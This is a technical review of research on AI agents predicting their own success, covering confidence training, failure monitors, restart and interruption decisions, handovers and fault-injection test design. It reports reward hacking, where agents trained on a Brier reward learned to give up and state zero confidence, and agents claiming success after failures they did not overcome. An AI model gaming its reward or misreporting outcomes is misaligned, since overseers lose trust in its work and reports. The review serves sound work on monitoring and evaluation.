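Xuan and colleagues used this kind of reward to train agents that search for answers and then state their confidence in the answer. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
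| Correctness plus full Brier term | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Correctness plus one third of the Brier term | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second row has by far the best calibration and discrimination, but the agent answers only half as many questions correctly. Accuracy fell with this reward in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations. Xuan and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, meaning the model found a way to earn reward without doing the task.

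This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which compares models whose stated confidence already matches their chance of being right. A model that states 0.9 when its chance is 0.4 averages a reward of −0.09, so at first it can do better by giving up and stating 0. At stated confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, so once the model states 0, the reward gives it no incentive to try again.

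The margin-separated reward is meant to close this loophole. A right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] and a wrong one earns −β₂c², so any right answer earns at least one point more than any wrong one. The rule is proper only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with a 0.4 chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 0.25. If the two are equal, the formula matches the reduced Brier term in the third row except for the weight and overall scale. The main choice therefore seems to be how much weight to give correctness relative to confidence.

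The improvement partly carried over to other tools. With a live web search service, calibration error fell for all three models, but AUROC got worse for two of them. A version trained to use a code interpreter raised its AUROC on AIME 2025 from 0.50 to 0.70, but its calibration error was still 0.52.

This training gives developers a confidence score when the agent answers. It doesn't teach the agent to judge early in a run, such as at step 5 of 50, whether the task will succeed. At that point there may be no answer to assess.

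### Confidence in the eventual outcome

In October 2026, Hathidara trained agents to make that earlier judgment. At every step, the agent writes its action and then a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Live training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and that outcome becomes the label for every step in the attempt.
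3. Each step earns the Brier reward for its stated confidence, plus a small bonus for writing the number in the right format.
4. The training compares each step with the group. A step's score is its attempt's outcome minus the group's success rate, plus the step's reward minus the group's average reward.
5. The training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

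Suppose two of the six attempts succeed and the average step reward is 0.70. Ignoring the format bonus, a step where the agent states 80% confidence scores 0.67 + 0.26 = 0.93 in a successful attempt and −0.33 − 0.34 = −0.67 in a failed one. A step where it states 30% in a failed attempt scores −0.33 + 0.21 = −0.12.

Hathidara also tried a cheaper offline version, which used one recorded run per game by an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The model saw the run up to some step, proposed the next action and stated its confidence. It earned reward for matching the recorded action and for predicting how the recorded run ended, but never acted in the environment. The table gives the AUROC of its confidence on new runs:

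| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two factored out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent did. The last column, which adjusts for those two facts, shows that the agent had still learned something beyond them, since the untrained model was near chance after the same adjustment. The WebShop figures are uncertain because they are based on only about 20 successful steps.

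Before training, the model's average certainty about its next words predicted success in ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.74, higher than its stated confidence reached after training. Training made this certainty a worse predictor than random guessing in TextWorld and WebShop, so a developer who trains stated confidence may lose a useful signal.

In offline training, almost any reward for good predictions worked. Six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 in WebShop, compared with 0.56 without a confidence reward. One of the six was the improper scoring rule 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether that rule distorted the probabilities.

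### What the live agent learned

Live training in ALFWorld lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to state lower confidence overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. This was much closer to its success rate before training, when 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always said 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

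An extra term in the reward may explain the larger errors in some versions. Hathidara added 0.10 × 4c(1 − c) to keep confidence away from 0 and 1, but this makes the rule improper, so an agent with no chance of success would earn the most by saying 14%. The two versions with this term had an average confidence of 16% and errors of about 0.11. The two that instead rewarded differences from the group's average confidence had errors of about 0.05. Hathidara didn't test the plain Brier reward live.

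Training also somewhat improved discrimination. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to write the number in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Even at the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

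The gain came mainly from recognizing sooner which tasks would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterward. No version met Hathidara's preset standard for improvement on this measure. The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the group has no successful attempt to compare them with, so training lowers confidence for that task from the first step onward.

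The agent didn't become better at choosing tasks, however. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks in which it had the most early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after.

In TextWorld, the agent became better at telling apart attempts at the same task in the first three steps. But an agent trained only on format scored about as well, so the confidence reward may not have caused the improvement. A 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld improved by only 0.03, which could be chance. Each live version had only one training run, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

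### A small model that reads the whole run

Training an agent isn't possible for someone who only has access to it through a company's interface. *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, from January 2026, leaves the agent alone and fits a small external model, a method it calls Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The model reads the probabilities that the agent gave to its own words and condenses them into 48 features of four kinds:

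- Dynamics (19 features): how confidence changes between steps, such as the largest drop.
- Position (14): how certain the agent was in its first and last steps.
- Stability (10): how evenly certainty is spread within each step, and how much that varies over the run.
- Structure (5): the number of steps and the amount of text in them.

It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. One version uses all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little. Such a simple model can learn from a few hundred labeled runs. The table compares the reduced version with two alternatives, giving calibration error first and AUROC second:

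| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Word probabilities in the last step, rescaled | Holistic Trajectory Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.07 / 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.10 / 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved enormously but ranking hardly at all. The model mostly learned how often agents fail there.

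Run length matters here too. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, the five structure features alone reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48 features. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks probably raised both figures, since the AUROCs on individual benchmarks were between 0.64 and 0.82.

The training sometimes carried over to new kinds of tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but its error on GPQA was 0.30. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam by risk as well as a version trained there, but its probabilities were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.50.

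A version trained on all seven benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, compared with 0.14 for a version trained on GAIA's 165 tasks. The version trained on GAIA's tasks had the better AUROC, 0.69 against 0.65.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, independently tested the method on agents that wrote shell commands, database queries and Python, using three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. In all nine combinations of model and task, at least one of two methods that require access to the model's internal activity did better, and the better of the two had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. The runs had at most ten turns.

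Holistic Trajectory Calibration currently needs a complete run, so it can help decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop an agent at step 20. The paper proves that an ideal predictor never gets worse as it sees more of a run. This means an early version is possible, but it might not be accurate. The current results depend partly on the final step and the total length, which are still unknown at step 20. A developer would have to train and test a separate version on partial runs.

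### How the training can go wrong

Training made Hathidara's ALFWorld agents better calibrated but no better at their tasks. They succeeded in 19% to 20% of attempts, about the same as before. This kind of training could also lower the success rate, because Hathidara's reward has the same weakness as the full Brier term that Xuan and colleagues tested. When the agent states confidence c, its reward for success is 2c higher than for failure. An agent that says 10% therefore gets only 0.2 more for completing the task than for failing, which gives it little incentive to rescue the run. Developers should track success rates throughout training and consider giving success more weight in the reward.

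The outcome labels can also be wrong. If a grader checks only that the sales agent saved a report, it will count the run with half the orders as a success. Training would then reward the agent for being confident in a run that a monitor needs to catch.

Calibration can also drift when developers continue to train the agent. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning on correctness alone raised average calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. Even training that improves the agent can cause drift, because an agent that learned to state about 10% confidence when it usually failed will be far too pessimistic if later training makes it succeed most of the time. Neither Hathidara nor Xuan and colleagues tested whether calibration lasted through further training, so developers should measure it again after every change to the model, tools or scaffold.

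The largest agent in these training experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion or fewer. A weak agent that fails four times out of five can improve its estimates a lot just by learning that it usually fails. A frontier agent that succeeds on most tasks would gain less from this and would have to identify its rarer failures, which may show no visible sign of trouble. Training it would also cost much more. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 attempts of at most 30 steps each, while a frontier agent's attempts can run to hundreds of steps, and each attempt needs a reliable check of its final result.

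## Deciding whether to continue, interrupt, restart or hand over

A success estimate is useful if it helps someone choose what to do next. Suppose completing a task is worth $100. An agent partway through has a 0.36 chance of success, and finishing the run will cost another $20. Starting over would cost $40 and have a 0.60 chance of success.

| Choice | Chance of success | Further cost | Expected value |
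| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 0.36 | $20 | $36 − $20 = $16 |
| Restart | 0.60 | $40 | $60 − $40 = $20 |
| Stop | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent should restart. The money it has already spent doesn't count, because no choice gets it back. In general, restarting is better than continuing when

(q − p) × V > extra cost of restarting

where p is the chance of success if the agent continues, q is the chance if it restarts, and V is the value of success. Here the agent should restart if p is below 0.40.

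Since 0.36 is close to that threshold, getting more evidence first may be worthwhile. Suppose a $1 test would move the estimate to 0.56 or 0.16, with equal chance. The agent would continue at 0.56, which is worth $36, and restart at 0.16, which is worth $20. The average is $28, or $27 after paying for the test, so testing first is better than restarting at once.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a weak model that can defer to a stronger one. In its simulations, the method failed when the weak model's probability estimates were poorly calibrated. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.80 when the true chance is 0.36 will continue when it should restart, even if its estimates rank runs well.

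An agent can easily overestimate its chance of success after a restart, because trouble in the first attempt suggests that the task is hard. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.90 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.30 chance. The average chance is 0.60. If the trouble so far makes it 80% likely that this task is hard, a new attempt has only a 0.42 chance. Restarting is then worth $2, and the agent should continue.

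### Actions that can't be undone

Suppose the agent has already sent a payment, and a new attempt would have a 10% chance of sending it again, at a loss of $100. This lowers the value of restarting from $20 to $10, so continuing is better.

Irreversible actions can also make both continuing and restarting worse. If a failed run does $50 of permanent damage, continuing is worth $36 − $32 − $20 = −$16 and restarting is worth $60 − $20 − $40 = $0, so neither is better than stopping.

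The best time to check is just before an action that can't be undone, while the agent can still continue, interrupt the run, restart or hand over. After Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, it could still have recovered at any point before it started moving the files.

### What false alarms cost

Li and colleagues measured how well an agent's stated confidence detects failures at two thresholds, halfway through research runs and at the end. The table applies their average rates to 1,000 runs, of which 620 will fail:

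| Time of check | Flag if confidence is below | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Flagged runs that would succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway | 0.8 | 384 | 181 | 32% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 595 | 335 | 36% |
| End | 0.8 | 285 | 15 | 5% |
| End | 0.9 | 471 | 64 | 12% |

These counts combine averages from 15 pairs of models and benchmarks, so a particular agent could do much better or worse. At the halfway point, a threshold of 0.9 flags 930 of the 1,000 runs, which is nearly the same as interrupting every run.

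Whether a flag justifies a restart depends on the cost of a run. Suppose success is worth $100, a full run costs c dollars, and a new attempt succeeds at the average rate of 38%. For a run flagged halfway at the 0.8 threshold, continuing is worth 32 − c/2 dollars and restarting is worth 38 − c, so restarting pays only if a run costs less than $12. For a run flagged at the end at the 0.9 threshold, keeping the answer is worth $12 and restarting is worth 38 − c, so restarting pays only if a run costs less than $26. Both limits are too high if the flagged tasks are harder than average.

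### When an interruption ruins a good run

The calculation so far covers restarts, but a monitor can also interrupt an agent and let it carry on, which rescues some runs and spoils others. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that interruptions raise the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Here p is the share of runs that would fail without interruptions, r is the share of those runs that interruptions rescue, and d is the share of runs that would otherwise succeed but that interruptions spoil.

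The researchers trained a small model to predict failure from a partial run. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted failure, a program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. These are the success rates without interruptions and the range over four versions with them:

| Agent | HotpotQA (factual questions) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
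| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% → 50–55% | 19% → 9–15% | 6% → 7–9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 67–70% | 34% → 23–31% | 15% → 13–16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 35–39% | 47% → 12–17% | 16% → 15–17% |

Interruptions helped a little in ALFWorld, where about 89% of runs failed without them. In a pilot there with Qwen3-8B, interruptions rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed but spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, interrupting helps only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail.

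On HotpotQA, all the observed harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. The interrupted agent often abandoned a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered more interruptions.

The predictor's high AUROC may also overstate how well it could time an interruption. The AUROC was calculated from steps pooled across only 21 tasks, so the predictor may mostly have distinguished hard tasks from easy ones. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, interrupting equally often but at random gave nearly the same success rate (49%, compared with 51% for the predictor).

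Even if the program had predicted failures perfectly and interrupted only those runs, success on HotpotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect way to choose. The researchers tested only simple interruptions, and a more specific correction might spoil fewer runs.

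### Reflecting during a run or restarting after it

Waiting until the end avoids disrupting a run that is going well. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, used this approach for agents that search the web:

1. The agent finishes and states its confidence in its answer.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns the answer.
3. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to ten attempts in total.
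4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the scaffold returns the answer with the highest confidence.

They set the threshold using separate practice questions. It was the lowest confidence level at which the answers at or above it were more accurate than average by a chosen percentage. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets, on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart:

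| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Restart with no information | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Restart with a summary of the last attempt | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
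| Restart with only the rejected answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Restarting matched or beat a vote among ten attempts in most cases, and it used far fewer attempts. Passing on a summary was the least accurate of the three restart methods every time, perhaps because the summary included the first attempt's mistakes.

Li and colleagues compared AUQ, which makes an agent reflect when its confidence drops during a run, with the version of restarting that passes rejected answers to the next attempt. Restarting was more accurate than AUQ with both models tested and on all three research benchmarks, for a similar total number of steps, including reflection and repeated attempts.

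Their version of AUQ let the agent reflect until its confidence rose above 0.8 or it ran out of steps. In the original method by Zhang and colleagues, the scaffold instead chose among three alternatives that the model produced in parallel. Since reflection can make an agent more confident in a bad plan, a loop that stops when confidence rises may stop even though the plan hasn't improved.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods only on research tasks, so the result may not hold for tasks in which the agent changes its environment. Web searches change nothing, so a second attempt starts from the same place as the first. An agent that edits files needs a scaffold that restores them before each new attempt, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Confidence during a run was also more informative in command-line tasks than in web research, so interrupting may work better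 on command-line tasks. AUQ's original gains came partly from ALFWorld and WebShop, where actions change a simulated environment.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Interrupting an agent is also wasteful if it was about to fix the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents using desktop applications and websites. They counted an error as self-corrected if the agent resolved it without help, even if the task later failed.

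Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in one set of tasks, on desktop applications and browsers, and 32.8% in a second set, on websites only. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors in the first set, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. The median correction took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the slowest took 78. These step counts leave out errors that agents never corrected, so they don't show how likely an agent is to correct an error that has already gone uncorrected for, say, five steps.

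Agents did not succeed more often when they corrected only some of the errors than when they corrected none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none. The 60.0% rate is probably higher partly because those tasks were easier.

The researchers also trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it, based on the task and up to five recent steps. About 70% of the errors it predicted would persist did persist, and it identified between 59% and 75% of all persistent errors, depending on the agent. If a monitor intervened whenever the system predicted that an error would persist, about three in ten of its interventions would therefore be unnecessary. A live monitor would also have to find the errors first, whereas the researchers had already marked where each one began. They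 didn't test any interventions, so the study can't show whether help would have fixed the errors that persisted.

These results support waiting two or three steps before interrupting if the error can be undone, but not if the agent's next action is irreversible.

### A monitor that checks answers with code

Some monitors check facts instead of predicting failure. Kaynar and colleagues built one for their fault-injection tests. After an error appears in a run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies these checks:

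- If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
- For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

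The agent can revise a rejected answer and submit it once more, so a wrong rejection need not ruin the run. Over all runs with an injected fault, the results were:

| Measure | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the language model's final check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| False answers | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| False answers with partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

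Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its advice from the effect of the code. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama agents, from 19% to 39% for the 8B model and from 33% to 55% for the 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer false answers, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor helped least with partial data, which agents tend to accept without question. It starts reviewing steps only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with this fault. Its final checks compare the answer with the data that the agent received, so in the sales run, the code would have added up the same 1,000 amounts and got the same $2.0 million.

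An earlier version of the monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. The model had no access to the correct answer, so it could only judge whether the answer looked invented. This is unreliable because a correct total that the agent calculated may not appear in any tool output, while a wrong total calculated from half the rows can look well supported. Recalculating confirms the correct total, but detecting the missing rows requires information from outside the run, such as the number of rows in the database.

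### Warnings that suggest another tool

*Outcome Monitors* checks each tool result as it arrives, using rules that a program derives from earlier fault-free runs or from public information about the tool. For example, a price must be positive, or a flight number in the result must match the one in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could try, but it never blocks an action.

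On ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% over four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max. The list of tools seems to have done most of the work. In a separate test with the two DeepSeek models, the monitor attached a general warning to every result:

| Note attached to each result | Tasks completed (of 114) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 |
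| Warning without a list of tools | 30 |
| Warning with a list of tools | 43 |

A monitor that detects a fault may do little good unless it also offers the agent another way to proceed. Warnings that named the exact problem made no detectable difference compared with general warnings, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 percentage points.

The monitor can only catch faults that its rules cover. When the researchers used faults modeled on real production incidents, it detected about 46% of them. With the DeepSeek Flash model, it caught 83% of the faults that broke a rule about a value, but it caught none of the eight truncated results with either DeepSeek model. Completion didn't improve on these tasks, and the agents finished about two thirds of them anyway.

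False warnings can also change what an agent does. Of 114 fault-free runs, 14 received at least one false warning. Compared with matching runs without the monitor, five runs changed from failure to success and five from success to failure. The paper doesn't establish that the method is safe for irreversible actions.

### When to ask a person

The cost rule also applies to questions. An agent should ask a question when the answer would raise the value of the task by more than the person's time costs. Suppose a $10 question would raise the chance of success in the opening example from 0.36 to 0.70. Continuing would then be worth $70 − $20 − $10 = $40, twice the value of a restart.

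A question can be worth asking even when the agent is confident. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a deletion is safe, which leaves a 5% chance of destroying $1,000 of data. The expected loss is $50, so a $10 question that prevents it is worth asking. But people can answer only a limited number of questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies policies for agents that share one person's attention. These policies decide when each agent searches, works or asks, and which question the person answers.

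Current agents aren't good at choosing when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts working. The agent could ask a simulated person, which gave the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the database tasks, with success in at least one of three attempts:

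| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask for missing information. The benchmark is deliberately strict, because an agent can't guess that information and needs all of it. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The GPT models mostly asked too little, while Gemini asked many irrelevant questions on the database tasks. Reinforcement learning improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, so agents can learn some of the judgment needed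 to ask well.

A developer shouldn't leave the decision to interrupt a run entirely to the agent. The scaffold can require approval for every deletion or payment, whether or not the agent has doubts.

### What to pass on

A full record isn't always the best thing to hand over. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a cheaper model start coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a stronger one take over. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task:

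| What the stronger model received | Claude pair | GPT pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No handover, cheaper model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Edited files and full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Edited files and the cheaper model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Original task, with all earlier work discarded | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

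For the Claude pair, discarding the work was cheaper and more successful than continuing from the full record. The last row assumes the stronger model does as well after a restart as it does alone. The researchers switched models at preset points, whether or not the run was in trouble, so the results don't show what happens when a monitor triggers the switch.

When the stronger model started and the cheaper one took over, removing the record lowered success from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair. An earlier agent's reasoning therefore seems more useful when that agent was more capable.

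Whoever takes over still needs facts that the files don't show. Suppose the sales agent becomes suspicious of its row count after saving the report and hands the task to a person. A useful note would cover three things:

- **Last verified state:** The orders table has the expected columns. Nobody has checked the sales total against a second source.
- **Unresolved anomalies:** The query returned exactly 1,000 rows, which may mean that the tool has a row limit.
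- **Actions that can't be undone:** None in the database. The report gives net sales as $1.9 million, and the agent can correct the file, but the manager may already have read it.

The note should include the query and its row count, so that the person can check the database before reading the agent's explanation.

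## Testing an agent's error detection before relying on it

A team can test its agent's error detection by making tools fail on purpose and recording what the agent does. Published failure rates are a poor substitute because they come from other models, scaffolds and tools. The team can borrow designs from three public test sets, but none of them scores noticing an error separately from recovering from it.

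### What existing test sets cover

| Test set | Tasks | Faults | Where a fault strikes | How it judges success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReliabilityBench | 20, in four simulated services | Timeouts, rate limits, and incomplete, outdated or reformatted data | Random calls | Code checks the end state |
| ToolMaze | 400, with 270 simulated tools | Loud and quiet, passing and permanent | A preset tool | Rules check for a finished task, or a stop if no route remains |
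| PaladinEval | Prompts from ToolBench, an older tool-use benchmark | Seven classes, mostly loud | One preset turn | GPT-5 grades the run against guidelines |

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts and in 75 of 80 when they were rate limits. A plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors and a Reflexion agent from 35 of 52. Both differences could be chance. Rewording the tasks and adding distractions had a larger effect, lowering Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

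Random faults make a test of error detection inefficient. At the main setting, each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault. The scheduling tasks took about two calls, so roughly two thirds of those runs would have had no fault.

ToolMaze introduces the same fault at the same preset tool for every model. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that warned that tools might fail. Recovery could mean retrying, taking another route, or stopping if no other route existed. On average, the models recovered from 81% of explicit faults that were temporary and 38% of those that were permanent. For silent faults, the rates were 28% and 18%, respectively.

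ToolMaze's warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate with quiet, temporary faults from 6% to 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. Kraishan's one-line instruction to check results had no effect. ToolMaze's prompt was more specific, telling agents to look for missing fields and unreasonable values and to stop if a step couldn't be done. Its quiet faults were also often obvious, such as physically impossible values or irrelevant responses. A team that tests only faults like these may overestimate how well a warning works on subtle ones.

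*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PaladinEval test set and a method that trains agents on examples of recovery and lets them look up similar past failures. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate from 22% to 80%, or to 49% without the lookup. PaladinEval also measures how often agents claim success after a failure they didn't overcome, and this rate fell from 82% of failures to 19%. But GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reward agents for recovering the way GPT-5 would.

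### Step 1: choose tasks and run them without faults

The tasks should come from the agent's intended work, and each should have an end state or answer that code can check. For the sales agent, the test could use a copy of the database with a known total of $4.0 million. Every run should start from a fresh copy so an agent's mistakes can't damage real data or affect the next run.

The team should run each task several times without faults, because agents are inconsistent even when their tools work. On Gupta's travel tasks, the plain agent succeeded in 87.5% of runs but succeeded in both runs on only 75% of tasks. Without repeated runs, the team could blame a fault for a failure that would have happened anyway.

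Tasks that the agent almost never completes are of little use for measuring recovery. Tasks that it sometimes fails are worth keeping, since errors in real work may be most common on tasks like these.

### Step 2: choose faults and check that they work

Each faulted run should contain one fault. These examples for the sales task combine loud and quiet faults, passing and permanent ones, and cases with and without another route to the goal:

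| Fault | Example | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loud, passing | The first query for refunds times out | Repeat the query |
| Loud, permanent, another route | The refunds table is locked, but a finance summary has the total | Use the summary |
| Loud, permanent, no other route | The refunds table is locked and nothing else lists refunds | Report that net sales are unavailable |
| Quiet, passing | The first query for orders returns half the rows | Count the rows and repeat the query |
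| Quiet, permanent, another route | Every query returns at most 1,000 rows | Ask the database for the sum |
| Quiet, permanent, no other route | The database has no September orders, as the dates show | Report that September is missing |

The team should inject some of these faults early in the run and others late. An early fault gives the agent more time to find the error but also more steps in which to build on it. A late fault tests the last check before the agent finishes or does something irreversible. A fault may not occur at the planned step, so the log should record the actual one. In Kraishan's study, faults occurred at a median of step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions took a median of seven calls.

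The agent must also have some way to discover a quiet fault before it uses the false value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault only if the agent could obtain contradicting evidence in time through its normal tools. In one fault, an airline tool reports that it changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again before telling the customer. A team can include faults with no such evidence to learn how much damage they do, but it shouldn't count missing them as the agent's failure to notice.

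Before the full test, the team should check the injection program. Kraishan's self-test confirmed that clean runs had no injected faults, that each fault occurred once, and that a corrupted result left the environment unchanged. Even so, the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their runs, because the agent never called the affected tool in the rest. Excluding runs without a fault can distort a comparison between agents that choose different tools, so the team should report results both for all runs and for those in which the fault occurred.

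### Step 3: record four results separately

| Result | What to record | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Whether the agent's text treats the result as a problem | The same step in fault-free runs |
| Change of course | Whether the agent checks the value, repairs the call or takes another route | How often it does this without a fault |
| Recovery | Whether the end state and answer are right | The success rate without a fault |
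| Final report | Whether the answer is correct, false or an honest failure, and whether it discloses any remaining problem | The known truth and the log |

Testing recovery requires checking both the end state and the agent's answer, since an agent can give the manager a wrong figure without changing the database. If the agent has no way left to complete the task, honestly reporting the failure is the right result, and the team should count it separately from completed tasks.

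To claim that an agent ignored evidence, the team also has to record when that evidence arrived. In experiments by He, Dong and colleagues, an agent relied on a false value in 44 runs where contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27 it came afterward, so those runs don't show that the agent disregarded evidence it already had.

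### Step 4: grade against known truth

Graders agree much better about whether an answer is right than about what kind of mistake the agent made, as Kaynar and colleagues found with their judge models. They measured this agreement on 216 runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 when the judges sorted the runs by type of behavior and 0.91 when they graded the answers.

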